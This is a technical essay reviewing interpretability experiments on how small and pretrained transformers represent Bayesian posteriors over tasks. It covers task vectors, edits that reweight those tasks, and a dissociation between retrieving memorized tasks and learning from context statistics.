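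## Setting the weights over tasks in small transformers

To set a posterior over tasks by hand, an experimenter has to know which tasks the model considers and what each one predicts, and nobody knows this for a pretrained language model. Yan and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch on data from exactly three tasks, found a task vector for each, and replaced the model's weights on the three vectors with random ones. They could calculate what a Bayesian predictor with those weights would output, which let them check both the size and the direction of each change. This is the most direct test so far of whether each task affects the output in proportion to its weight.

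In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) also use synthetic tasks with exact posteriors, but they make the set of possible tasks too large to memorize. Yan and colleagues want the model to memorize its tasks because they are testing task retrieval.

### Three kinds of data with a known posterior

In the first data source, each task is a six-sided die. Before training, Yan and colleagues drew three dice at random, with every combination of face probabilities equally likely. Each sequence consists of 128 rolls of one die, and the model predicts the next roll. If die $k$ shows face $a$ with probability $p_{k,a}$, and face $a$ has come up $n_a$ times, the posterior is

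$$P(k\mid C)=\frac{\prod_a p_{k,a}^{\,n_a}}{\sum_{j}\prod_a p_{j,a}^{\,n_a}}.$$

Suppose three dice each land on a favored face half the time and on each other face with probability 0.1. Die A favors six, die B favors one and die C favors three. After the rolls 6, 6, 1, the likelihoods are 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 for A, 0.005 for B and 0.001 for C. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03, and the predicted chance of another six is 0.42.

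As with the two coins, a long run of sixes would distinguish this predictor from one that matches frequencies, because the Bayesian prediction can't exceed 0.5, die A's probability of rolling a six.

The second data source is linear regression. A task is a vector $w_k$ of six weights, and a sequence contains 64 pairs of an input $x$ and an output, which is $w_k\cdot x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior depends on how well each task's weights fit the earlier pairs:

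$$P(k\mid C)\propto\exp\Big(-2\sum_i (y_i-w_k\cdot x_i)^2\Big).$$

If one task's total squared error is 1 larger than another's, the odds of the first task relative to the second fall by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The third is a Markov chain over six tokens, in which the probability of each token depends only on the previous token. A task is a six-by-six table of transition probabilities. Its likelihood is the product of the probabilities it assigns to the transitions in the sequence, so the first token alone provides no evidence about which chain generated the sequence.

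The dice and Markov chain models have six layers, and the regression model has 16. Each took 10 to 50 minutes to train on a single consumer graphics card.

### Four properties of the hidden states

Yan and colleagues define the task vector for task $k$ as the average hidden state under that task, minus the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long context:

$$\theta_k=\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid z=k]-\mu_t\big).$$

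Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ in some layer and $\mu_t$ is its mean over all tasks. In practice, the averages are over 1,024 sequences per task and a few dozen late positions, where the posterior has largely settled on one task. The three vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane and form the corners of a triangle.

They then state four properties that the hidden states should have if the model retrieves tasks in a Bayesian way. The first is stability, which means that after a long context, the hidden state should depend only on the task and the current token. At the last position, task and token left at most 8.4% of the variation unexplained in any layer they report, and at most 2.5% in the dice model.

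The second property is additivity of vectors, not of log odds. The task and the current token should each add their own vector to the hidden state, without interacting. In the dice model, the interaction accounted for at most 1.3% of the variation that the task and token explain. In the Markov model, it was small at first and then grew quickly.

| Layer of the Markov model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
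|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that task and token leave unexplained | 0.037 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Share of the explained variation due to interaction | under 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |

The growth makes sense because the late layers turn the state into a prediction, and the right prediction depends on the task and the token jointly. The growth is also a reason to edit the middle layers.

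The third property is interpolation. While the task is still uncertain, the hidden state should contain a weighted average of the task vectors:

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}.$$

The task weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are nonnegative and sum to one, and $\nu_{s_t}$ is the vector for the current token. In the fourth layer of the Markov model, this formula explained 90% of the variation, but it still explained 58% when random vectors of the same length replaced the task vectors, presumably because the token vector accounts for much of the variation.

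The fourth and strongest property is that the task weights match the posterior. In the same layer, the task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability at nearly every position, and a regression on the task weights explained 98% of the variation in the posterior. For random vectors, the top tasks matched at 72% of positions and the regression explained 16% of the variation. The match also held when the fit allowed negative weights, so it wasn't created by constraining the weights to be nonnegative.

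A state with the fourth property also has the third and, once the posterior has settled on one task, the first two. But all this evidence is observational.

### Replacing the weights

To test whether the later layers use the weights, Yan and colleagues ran the model up to a chosen layer and replaced the hidden state at each position with

$$h'_t=\mu_t+\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k+(I-P)(h_t-\mu_t).$$

$P$ projects a vector onto the plane of the three task vectors, so $I-P$ keeps everything outside that plane. The formula replaces the original component in the plane with the mixture that has the target weights $w_k$. The remaining layers then run as usual.

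Suppose the hidden state for the three hypothetical dice had only three dimensions and the task vectors were (2, 0, 0) for A, (−1, 1, 0) for B and (−1, −1, 0) for C. After the rolls 6, 6, 1, the state minus the mean might be (1.43, 0.13, 0.70). Its first two coordinates match those of 0.81 times A's vector plus 0.16 times B's plus 0.03 times C's, and these coefficients are the posterior weights. The third coordinate holds something unrelated to the task. If the target weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the edit changes the state to (−0.40, 0.20, 0.70).

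A Bayesian predictor with the new weights should assign a six a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, down from 0.42. It should assign 0.30 to a one, 0.22 to a three and 0.10 to each other face. The unedited prediction has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.17 from this target, and a perfect response to the edit would reduce the divergence to zero.

Yan and colleagues' proof that two further blocks can produce the right mixture shows one way in which later layers could respond. The first block has one hidden unit for each pair of a task and a token, so 18 units for three Markov chains over six tokens. The unit for task $i$ and token $j$ computes

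$$\max\big(0,\ \beta_{t,i}+\mathbf{1}[s_t=j]-1\big).$$

The unit for task $i$ and token $j$ has a value equal to the weight on task $i$ if the current token is $j$, and zero otherwise, because a weight can't exceed one. Each unit then adds task $i$'s prediction after token $j$, scaled by the unit's value, and the sum over units is the posterior predictive. The second block takes the logarithm, which the final softmax reverses. Neither block needs attention, so in this construction the prediction depends only on the edited state at the current position.

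### How closely the outputs followed

The edits moved the outputs most of the way to their targets in all three models.

| Data | Measure of distance from the target | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

For scale, if the target gives two outcomes equal probability, a model that gives them 0.80 and 0.20 has a divergence of about 0.22, and one that gives them 0.67 and 0.33 has about 0.06. The match for Markov chains is thus good but not exact. The remaining error in regression is about twice the standard deviation of the noise in the data.

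Some of the remaining error may come from the edit itself. If the vector for the current token lies partly in the task plane, the edit deletes that part, and predicting a Markov chain requires the current token. The part of the state outside the plane may still contain evidence about the original task. Even an unedited transformer doesn't predict perfectly, so some error would remain after a flawless edit.

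Hard selection is the main alternative hypothesis this experiment can test. It would match the target near the corners of the triangle and miss it in the middle. With the hypothetical dice, hard selection has a divergence of only 0.005 when the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, but 0.22 when all three are equal. Yan and colleagues compared the edited outputs with those of an ideal hard selector across the triangle. In all three experiments, the selector's error grew sharply toward the middle, while the edited model's error stayed low throughout.

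The averages differ less. In the Markov model, hard selection, which moves all the weight to the most likely task, gave an average divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the full set of weights. Hard selection often does fairly well because most random weightings clearly favor one task. If the weights are drawn uniformly from the triangle, one task has more than half the weight in three draws out of four. The pattern across the triangle is therefore better evidence than the average.

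Averaging the tasks' logits is harder to rule out. For the hypothetical dice with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it would give a six a probability of 0.17 instead of 0.18, and each face that no die favors 0.12 instead of 0.10. The divergence from the true mixture is only 0.01, smaller than the error that remained in the trained dice model. The gap could be larger for the dice in the experiment, which Yan and colleagues drew at random. Scoring each edited output against both kinds of average would show which one the model computes.

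### Wrong vectors and wrong corners

Any large disturbance of the hidden state might change the output, so the experiment needs control edits that should fail. Yan and colleagues ran such edits in the fourth layer of the Markov model. Some of these edits keep the task plane but assign the wrong vectors to the tasks.

| Edit | Divergence from the target |
|---|---|
| Correct task vectors | 0.062 |
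| Triangle rotated by 30° within the plane | 0.075 |
| Triangle rotated by 60° within the plane | 0.112 |
| Two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
| Triangle rotated by a random angle (average of 12) | 0.143 |
| All three vectors assigned to the wrong tasks | 0.198 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.223 |
| No edit | 0.23 |

Random vectors had almost no effect, but this is a weak control. A random plane in a 128-dimensional space barely overlaps with the task plane, so the edit leaves the original task weights nearly intact.

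The swaps are more informative because every edit in the first six rows writes to the same plane. If only the plane mattered, these edits would work equally well, but swapping two vectors more than doubled the divergence, and assigning all three to the wrong tasks more than tripled it.

A Bayesian predictor would also diverge from the target after a swap. If an experimenter means to set the weights on the hypothetical dice to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 but swaps the vectors for A and B, the model receives weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. It should then give a six a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.18. We would therefore expect the higher divergence if the later layers treat each corner as a particular task. A good match between the output and the prediction for the swapped weights would be positive evidence for the hypothesis.

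The rotations are a little harder to interpret because some of them create states that no set of posterior weights would produce, as well as giving the tasks the wrong weights. The three task vectors are 114, 116 and 130 degrees apart, so they form a nearly regular triangle, and rotating it by 60 degrees puts its corners outside the original.

Another worry is that the triangle might come from the labels, since Yan and colleagues used each sequence's true task to compute the averages. They repeated the analysis without labels, by removing the effect of the current token, finding the directions of greatest variation, and letting a clustering algorithm divide the hidden states into three groups. Every group contained sequences from only one task. Editing with the group averages reduced the divergence from 0.232 to 0.063, almost exactly as before. (They used the labels only afterward, to match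 the groups to the tasks.)

When they skipped the step that removes the token's effect, the clusters were still pure but the edit worked less well, with a divergence of 0.093. At this layer the token affects the hidden state about as much as the task does, so the directions of greatest variation mix the two. An experimenter who didn't know this might underestimate how closely the model follows its weights over tasks.

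### Editing a task or editing the answer

In the dice experiment, unlike in the other two, no edit to the model at a single position can show whether its hidden state encodes the posterior or the next roll's probabilities. Each weighting of the three dice implies one set of probabilities for the next roll, and those probabilities determine the weighting, at least for typical dice, so a linear map relates the two encodings. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* makes the same point about one family of hidden Markov models, in which the belief and the next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent.

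In a Markov chain, the same weights imply different predictions after different tokens. Suppose chain A moves from token 1 to token 2 with probability 0.9 and chain B with probability 0.1, while both move from token 3 to token 2 with probability 0.5. Raising A's weight from 0.2 to 0.6, with the rest on B, should raise the predicted probability of token 2 from 0.26 to 0.58 if the current token is 1, and leave it at 0.5 if the current token is 3. Adding the same offset to the logits after every token can't produce both results. In regression, too, the change in the prediction has to depend on the input.

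The Markov and regression results are good evidence that the edit changes a representation of the task, which later layers combine with the current token or input. They don't show that the representation is a distribution over separate tasks. The average of three dice, weighted by the posterior, is also a possible die. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, it shows a six 18% of the time. Similarly, averaging three transition tables gives another transition table, and averaging three sets of regression weights gives another set. A model that represents only the blended task would therefore make the same next prediction as one that represents a distribution over the three tasks.

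With three sufficiently different tasks, both descriptions contain the same information. They imply different responses to further evidence, since a model that is certain about a blended die would not update after another roll.

### What happens to the weights after another roll

Suppose an experimenter sets the weights on the hypothetical dice to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 once, after the rolls 6, 6, 1. If the next roll is another six, Bayes' rule multiplies the weights by each die's chance of a six (0.5, 0.1 and 0.1) and rescales them to 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. The predicted chance of a six should then rise from 0.18 to 0.32. A model that drops the edit and recomputes the posterior from all four rolls would predict 0.48. A model that puts all its weight on the blended die would stay at 0.18.

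Yan and colleagues impose the target weights at every position, so the prediction in their experiment should be 0.18 again, whatever the model would have done with the extra roll. This means the experiment can't show whether the model updates its weights after a new roll. It also can't distinguish a model that is uncertain which of three dice is being rolled from one that is certain the die is a blend of the three.

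The edit can't test additivity in log odds either, because it sets the weights instead of shifting them and so overrides all the evidence in the context. To test additivity, an experimenter would have to multiply the model's current odds by a fixed factor and check whether the effect is the same after short and long contexts. The same formula could make this edit, since the weights can be read from the state before they are replaced.

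An experimenter could test updating with a simple change to the procedure, editing only one position. The result would depend on the layer, because an edit after the fourth of six layers can affect later positions only through the attention in the last two.

### When the posterior appears only at the end

Yan and colleagues found weights in the middle layers that already matched the posterior. In Mohammadpour and Franke's transformers, the corresponding variable becomes a posterior only in the final layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the output.

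Their models infer a parent's value, positive or negative, from one or two children that each copy it with probability $p$. One child should change the parent's log odds by $\lambda=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, two children that agree should change them by $2\lambda$, and two that disagree should leave them unchanged. At $p=0.8$, the probability that the parent matches its children should be 0.80 after one child and 0.94 after two that agree.

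Attention averages in these models, so it can't produce the difference between 0.80 and 0.94. When two tokens are present, each contributes 0.54 to 0.57 times the vector it contributes alone. Two agreeing children therefore move the belief direction about as far as one, and the model distinguishes only positive, negative and zero.

The normalization accounts for the missing factor of about two. Each token's vector has a part that encodes its value and a larger part that encodes which of the three variables it is. The identity parts of the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points in the opposite direction. Averaging two children that agree therefore preserves the value part but shrinks the identity part. The value part is then a larger share of the state, so it comes out larger when the normalization divides by the state's overall size.

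In a simplified version, suppose the value part has length 1 and is at right angles to the identity part, which has length 5. After one child, the value part is $1/\sqrt{1+25}=0.20$ of the total length. After two children that agree, it is $1/\sqrt{1+6.25}=0.37$, or 1.9 times as much. The larger the identity part, the closer this factor gets to the 2 that Bayes' rule requires.

The mechanism is approximate. In one context per model, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the model to predict the parent after both children. In that context, the model's log odds were still correct after one child but fell short of $2\lambda$ after two agreeing children. The state shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the normalization amplified the belief too little.

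The same mechanism explains a result of the intervention described earlier, in which Mohammadpour and Franke added multiples of the belief direction. Adding one unit, the amount a single child contributes, raised the parent's log odds by slightly less than $\lambda$ after one child. After two children, the effect was larger by almost exactly the normalization factor. Additivity therefore fails in these models because of how they count evidence.

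It also means the edited variable isn't a weight in Yan and colleagues' sense. The same value can stand for a probability of 0.80 or 0.94, depending on how many children the model has seen, so an experimenter who wants to set the parent's probability has to account for that number.

The intervention doesn't test updating. Only one of each model's two attention layers carries useful information, and the edit comes after that layer, so an edited belief has almost no way to influence the next position.

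### Other edits scored against an exact belief

Most other experiments of this kind edit beliefs about the current hidden state of a process, not about which task generated the context, but they also have to find the right directions to edit. *Pretty Linear Liars* shows how much the results depend on the choice of directions, using a four-layer transformer trained on a three-state hidden Markov model. The study set the belief to each of 496 values and measured the squared distance between the edited output and the exact prediction.

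| Way of finding the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error after editing the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without regularization | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Probe with regularization | 0.0040 | 0.00195 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.00188 |

The probe that read the belief most accurately was useless for editing it. For each principal direction of variation in the activations, a regression probe's weight is

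$$\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance}+\lambda/n},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularization and $n$ the number of samples. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 1 and a variance of 10, and another has a covariance of 0.00001 and a variance of 0.000001. Without regularization, their weights are 0.1 and 10, so the nearly silent direction dominates. If $\lambda/n$ is 0.01, the first weight barely changes and the second falls to 0.001. In the trained transformer, the plane that the unregularized probe found was almost perpendicular to the one from alignment search.

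Class means avoid this problem. They amount to regressing the hidden state on the task, instead of the task on the hidden state, so a direction in which the state hardly varies can't dominate. The agreement between Yan and colleagues' labeled and unlabeled estimates also suggests that no such direction dominates. Their edit is also more demanding than the one in *Pretty Linear Liars*, which is made at the final normalization, with little more than the map to the logits after it.

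Partial edits give the clearest parallel to intermediate task weights. In *Beliefs in feedback*, transformers trained on two interacting agents represent their belief about each agent in a separate subspace. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the predictions about 98% of the way from their original values to the exact target, which assumes that the belief about the other agent stays the same. This is evidence that the edit changed only the intended belief. Inserting only part of the new belief produced intermediate predictions. However, the experimenters couldn't steer the models effectively on some of the processes they tried.

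Pretrained models have to infer the process itself before they can track its hidden state. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gives six of them 20,000-token sequences from unfamiliar hidden Markov models and edits their belief about the hidden state near the end, when their predictions have stopped improving. The edits worked best in the last third of the layers. After edits in early layers, later layers often replaced the prediction implied by the inserted belief with the original one, even when the edit covered the last 5,000 positions. The later layers may be recovering the original belief from parts of the model's internal state that the edit didn't touch.

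The study also addresses the problem that a belief includes the prediction for the next token. It changed the belief in ways that left this prediction the same, and the change was still readable from later layers. Whether the change affects predictions beyond the next token remains open. The dice experiment has no such test, since any change in the belief there also changes the next prediction.

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare decoding a belief with editing it in the same subspace. They use a probe to find eight dimensions that encode the belief in Qwen3-1.7B, swap the values in those dimensions between two sequences, and check the output against an explicit algorithm's prediction. They repeat this for processes with different amounts of randomness in their transitions and outputs. Because they decode and edit the same dimensions, the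 comparison can reveal beliefs that are easy to decode but have little influence on the output.

A belief can also guide a decision. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares a language model's recommendations with those of an explicit Bayesian assistant. The paper averages the hidden states from 500 cases in which the assistant had a strong belief about some feature, mixes that average in equal parts with the model's own states, and checks whether the model's recommendation changes exactly when the assistant's would. Using a random vector instead barely changed the recommendations.

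This is a coarser test than comparing probabilities, because many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation. The edit also had to be large to have an effect, covering 33 token positions and eight layers. Like the repeated edits to the dice model, it gives the network little chance to carry a changed belief forward by itself.

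## Novel tasks and contexts that edits of task weights do not reach

Editing task weights only makes sense if the context came from one of the weighted tasks. Suppose a model has weights only for the three hypothetical dice, which favor six, one and three, and its context contains rolls of a fourth die that lands on two half the time. Each of the three dice lands on two with probability 0.1, so any weighted average of them also gives 0.1 instead of the correct 0.5. Counting gets much closer, because after 20 twos in 40 rolls, the formula for a die with unknown face probabilities gives (20 + 1)/(40 + 6) = 0.46.

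Yan and colleagues found that the same small transformers use both strategies. The models use task retrieval for tasks they have memorized, and editing the task weights can control this retrieval. For novel tasks, they learn from context statistics: face counts for dice, transition counts for Markov chains, and estimated regression weights for linear regression.

### When a model stops memorizing tasks

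Yan and colleagues varied how much a model could memorize by drawing 90% of the training sequences from three common tasks and 10% from a pool of up to 1,024 rare ones. They tested the models on novel tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, and measured whether each model's predictions were closer to the exact posterior predictive over its training tasks or to a predictor that uses context statistics.

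With few rare tasks, the models were closer to task retrieval. As the number of rare tasks grew, they shifted to using context statistics and predicted novel tasks well. The shift happened with all three kinds of data, and earlier in training when there were more rare tasks.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, had found a similar shift with tasks that were all equally common. Their transformers received up to 16 examples of a regression problem with eight weights. With up to about 64 training tasks, the models matched the posterior-weighted average over those tasks and did poorly on new ones. With many more, they approached ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the prompt alone:

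$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ holds their outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The models could then solve new tasks almost optimally, although retrieval would have given them a lower training loss.

Increasing the number of rare tasks also reduces the data for each one. With 1,024 rare tasks, each supplied about 375 of the 3.84 million sequences used to train a Markov model. Yan and colleagues separated the two factors by raising the rare tasks' total share along with their number, so each task kept the same amount of data. The table shows the logarithm of the ratio of the model's divergence from task retrieval to its divergence from context statistics. Negative values mean retrieval fits better.

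| Number of rare tasks | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tasks share 10% of the data | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | 0.90 |
| Each rare task keeps the same amount of data | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 |

The shift disappears in the second row, so Yan and colleagues conclude that shrinking data per task causes it. Widening the model only delayed the shift, from about 32 rare tasks at a width of 32 to about 390 at a width of 512. The evidence is a little less clear at 1,024 rare tasks, where keeping the data per task constant would need more than 100% of the training data. In the closest possible run, each task had half the intended amount, and the model shifted.

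The regression results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Giving Raventós and colleagues' models more data per task moved them toward retrieval when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, as one would expect, but further toward ridge regression when there were more than about 33,000.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to reconcile the two. It models training as a tradeoff between how well a strategy predicts the data and how complex it is, and memorization becomes more complex with every added task. With a moderate number of tasks, the paper's transformers first learned the general strategy and later replaced it with memorization. The time they took to switch grew faster than the number of tasks. The regression models above the threshold might therefore have memorized their tasks eventually, but quadrupling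 the training time of a smaller model didn't move its threshold.

### Why novel tasks need more room

The vectors for the three common tasks lie in a plane. The possible dice form a five-dimensional family, because a die has six face probabilities that must sum to one. If a model could distinguish ten positions in each direction, the plane would hold 100 states and the family would contain 100,000 dice. Many dice would have to share a state, so the model would make the same prediction for them.

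A model could avoid this by packing the states very close together and reading tiny differences between them. Yan and colleagues rule that out by assuming a limit, $L$, on how fast the prediction can change as the state moves. They prove that somewhere in the family the state must lie at least

$$\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star}-1}$$

away from the task plane. Here $d_0$ is the number of dimensions along which the right prediction varies, $k_\star$ is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, and $\delta$ is the largest prediction error allowed. The constants $c$ and $C$ depend on the model and the family of tasks, but not on either dimension.

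The bound is strong only when $d_0$ is much larger than $k_\star$. For the dice, the ratio is 5/2, so the second term is about a fifth of $C$, and the bound could easily fall below zero. The theorem also shows only that the states must leave the plane, and does not constrain the angle. A model that memorized many rare tasks would also need extra directions for their vectors, so activity outside the plane doesn't by itself show that a model is learning from context statistics.

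### Suppressing one mode at a time

To test whether the two modes use different parts of the hidden state, Yan and colleagues suppressed one part at a time in models trained with many rare tasks. If $P$ projects onto the chosen subspace, the edited state is

$$h'=h-\gamma Ph.$$

With $\gamma=1$, this would remove the component. They used values between 1.5 and 2.5, which reverse its sign. At 2.5, the component becomes −1.5 times its original value.

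The task plane came from the common tasks' vectors, as in the experiment that replaced the task weights. The other subspace came from a search by gradient ascent for the directions whose suppression most raised the loss on rare tasks, six for dice and Markov chains and two for regression. The search used rare tasks because a model that can't memorize them has to infer them from context, as it does with novel tasks. It excluded the task plane and most of the directions that encode the current token, since losing the token would damage every prediction.

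The table shows the damage in the middle layers as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is the total reduction in loss from the context. At 100%, the model does as badly as if it had learned nothing from the context.

| Data | Task plane suppressed: common tasks | Task plane suppressed: novel tasks | Second subspace suppressed: common tasks | Second subspace suppressed: novel tasks | Random directions suppressed |
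|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 95.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chains | 132.0 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 99.6 | 3.0 |
| Linear regression | 83.6 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 85.4 | 1.9 |

This pattern is a double dissociation, in which each edit damages a different ability and largely spares the other. It is better evidence for separate mechanisms than either edit alone, because a single edit might damage one ability more only because that ability is more fragile. Values above 100% can occur because reversing a component can push the model toward a wrong task, which is worse than having no information about the task.

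The random directions are a necessary control because even a random plane barely overlaps with the task plane (0.016 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1). The random directions in the table were as perpendicular to the task plane as the learned ones, but suppressing them did almost no damage. However, the hidden state probably varies much less along them, so a stricter control would use directions along which it varies as much as it does along the learned ones.

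The search used no data from common tasks, so it didn't choose directions for sparing them. But it excluded the task plane, which partly builds in the separation. Yan and colleagues therefore ran another search without that restriction, in a Markov model. Early in training, the directions that mattered most for novel tasks overlapped with the task plane five to nine times as much as random directions would. By the end, the overlap in the middle layers had fallen to chance, so the model had learned the separation.

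Probing would have been misleading here. In the fourth layer of the same model, the directions from which a probe could best read the transition statistics had an overlap of 0.84 with the task plane, while the directions that affected the loss had an overlap of 0.01. The part of a novel task's state that lies in the plane carries information, apparently about which common tasks the novel task resembles, but the model's predictions for novel tasks hardly depend on it.

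The dissociation also depends on depth. In the last layer of the Markov model, suppressing the second subspace damaged common tasks more than novel ones (about 113% versus 65%), presumably because both modes must feed into the same prediction there.

For dice, the second subspace mostly encodes face frequencies by the last layer. For Markov chains, it encodes how often each token has followed the current one, but only readably from the fourth layer on. In the regression model's later layers, it tracks the predicted answer to the current question and contains almost no information about the estimated weights. Its two directions could hold only part of a six-number estimate, but suppressing them still looks more like damaging an answer than removing an inferred task.

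### Whether the second mode is Bayesian

Ridge regression is exact Bayesian inference if every weight has a normal prior with variance 1, just as the counting formula is for the die, despite the word "non-Bayesian" in Raventós and colleagues' title. The models depart from the prior that contains only their training tasks. When Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one, the models instead learned the estimator that is optimal for that distribution. This suggests that they learn the shape of the distribution their tasks are drawn from.

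Wurgaft and colleagues treat both modes as Bayesian predictors with different priors, and a model's output as a weighted average of the two. With three fitted parameters, this account predicted their transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. This is good evidence for the behavioural claim, but it doesn't establish the representational one because their method doesn't examine the network's internals.

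One Bayesian predictor could even produce both modes. Suppose it gives each of the three hypothetical dice a prior probability of 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over all possible dice. Three twos in a row have probability 0.1³ = 0.001 under each known die, and (1/6)(2/7)(3/8) = 0.018 under an unknown one. The probability that the die is unknown is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.018}{0.1\times0.018+0.9\times0.001}\approx0.66,$$

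and the predicted chance of another two is about 0.33. The known dice have only a third of the weight left, so moving that weight among them can change the predicted chance of a six by at most 0.13. Before any rolls, it could have changed it by 0.36. After six twos in a row, the largest possible change is less than 0.002. A task-weight edit that fails on a novel task may therefore be exactly what Bayes' rule predicts.

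The double dissociation can't show whether the second subspace holds a posterior, because Yan and colleagues suppressed its contents and didn't set them to chosen values. A better test would use two contexts that give the same prediction from different amounts of evidence. The counting formula gives another six a probability of 5/16 after 4 sixes in 10 rolls, and the same probability, 20/64, after 19 sixes in 58 rolls. An experimenter could copy the second subspace's component from the long context into the short one, once, and then add ten sixes to the short context. The prediction should rise to 30/74 = 0.41 if the component holds a posterior that the model goes on to update, or to 15/26 = 0.58 if the model recounts the rolls in its context.

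Another useful edit would change only the probability that the task is unknown. Raising this probability should move the output toward the counting predictor without changing the relative weights of the known tasks.

### A language with no short summary

Task vectors also require a hidden state that stays stable in long contexts. Yan and colleagues built a language in which the hidden state is not stable. Each task in it is a string of 20 balanced brackets, whose characters appear in order, at random positions, among meaningless tokens.

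The number of unmatched brackets is not enough to predict the next character, as the shorter strings `(()())` and `()()` show. After three brackets, the model has seen `(()` in the first string and `()(` in the second. Both have one unmatched opening bracket, but the next character is an opening bracket in the first string and a closing bracket in the second.

The trained transformer didn't rely on such a summary. Across its layers, the number of unmatched brackets left 58 to 84% of the variation in the hidden state unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets so far left only 2 to 4%. Because the hidden state keeps changing with the history, the average state for a task has no stable meaning, and there is no fixed set of task vectors to reweight.

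This doesn't count against Bayesian inference. The brackets seen so far determine the posterior, since the strings still possible are exactly those that begin with them. A model could use that information without storing a weight for each string. Replacing the model's encoding of one bracket history with its encoding of another would be a more suitable edit than changing task weights.

A long memory alone doesn't cause the problem. In Markov chains where each token depends on the previous five, the task and current token left 77% of the variation unexplained, but using the last five tokens with the task reduced this to 2%. Yan and colleagues found the same two modes in chains with a memory of up to ten tokens. With eight possible tokens, the shift to context statistics came at about 360 rare tasks for a memory of one token, 70 for two and 10 for three. They interpret this as support for the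 dimension argument because longer memories create larger families of tasks. But each task also has many more transition probabilities to memorize, which alone could lower the threshold.

### Word tasks in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were 12 word tasks, such as antonyms and translation, from Todd and colleagues' function-vector experiments. The novel tasks were odd transformations, such as doubling the input word or spelling the usual answer backward.

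In the layer where the pattern was clearest, 41 to 71% of the way through each model, the 12 task vectors explained 51 to 70% of the variation in the hidden states for familiar tasks. For novel tasks, they explained at most 12% in 11 of the models. In a smaller set of five familiar tasks, the largest task weight belonged to the correct task at least 97% of the time after four examples.

The exception was Google's Gemma-3-4B, where the vectors explained 70% for familiar tasks and 41% for novel ones. They also explained 38% for ordinary prose with no task in it, so most of the apparent overlap comes from something common to all the model's hidden states. Yan and colleagues do not explain the exception, but they note that Gemma was the only multimodal model in the set.

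I think the novel tasks' low scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The 12 vectors came from the familiar tasks, so even a familiar task might fall mostly outside their subspace if it were left out. To see how much of the gap is due to novelty, one could leave out antonyms, for example, and measure how well the other 11 vectors explain antonym prompts. The models also often failed at the familiar tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median accuracy was 17%, even though the task weights identified the task perfectly after 20 examples.

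These results are observational, but Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) intervened in pretrained models in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They identified some attention heads that help a model recognize which labels are possible and others that help it match a label to the query, and found that disabling each kind affected a different part of performance. However, their "task subspace" is the span of the labels' output vectors, and the label-matching heads work inside it. A novel task that reuses familiar labels would stay within that subspace, so the experiments don't test whether novel and familiar tasks occupy different parts of the hidden state.
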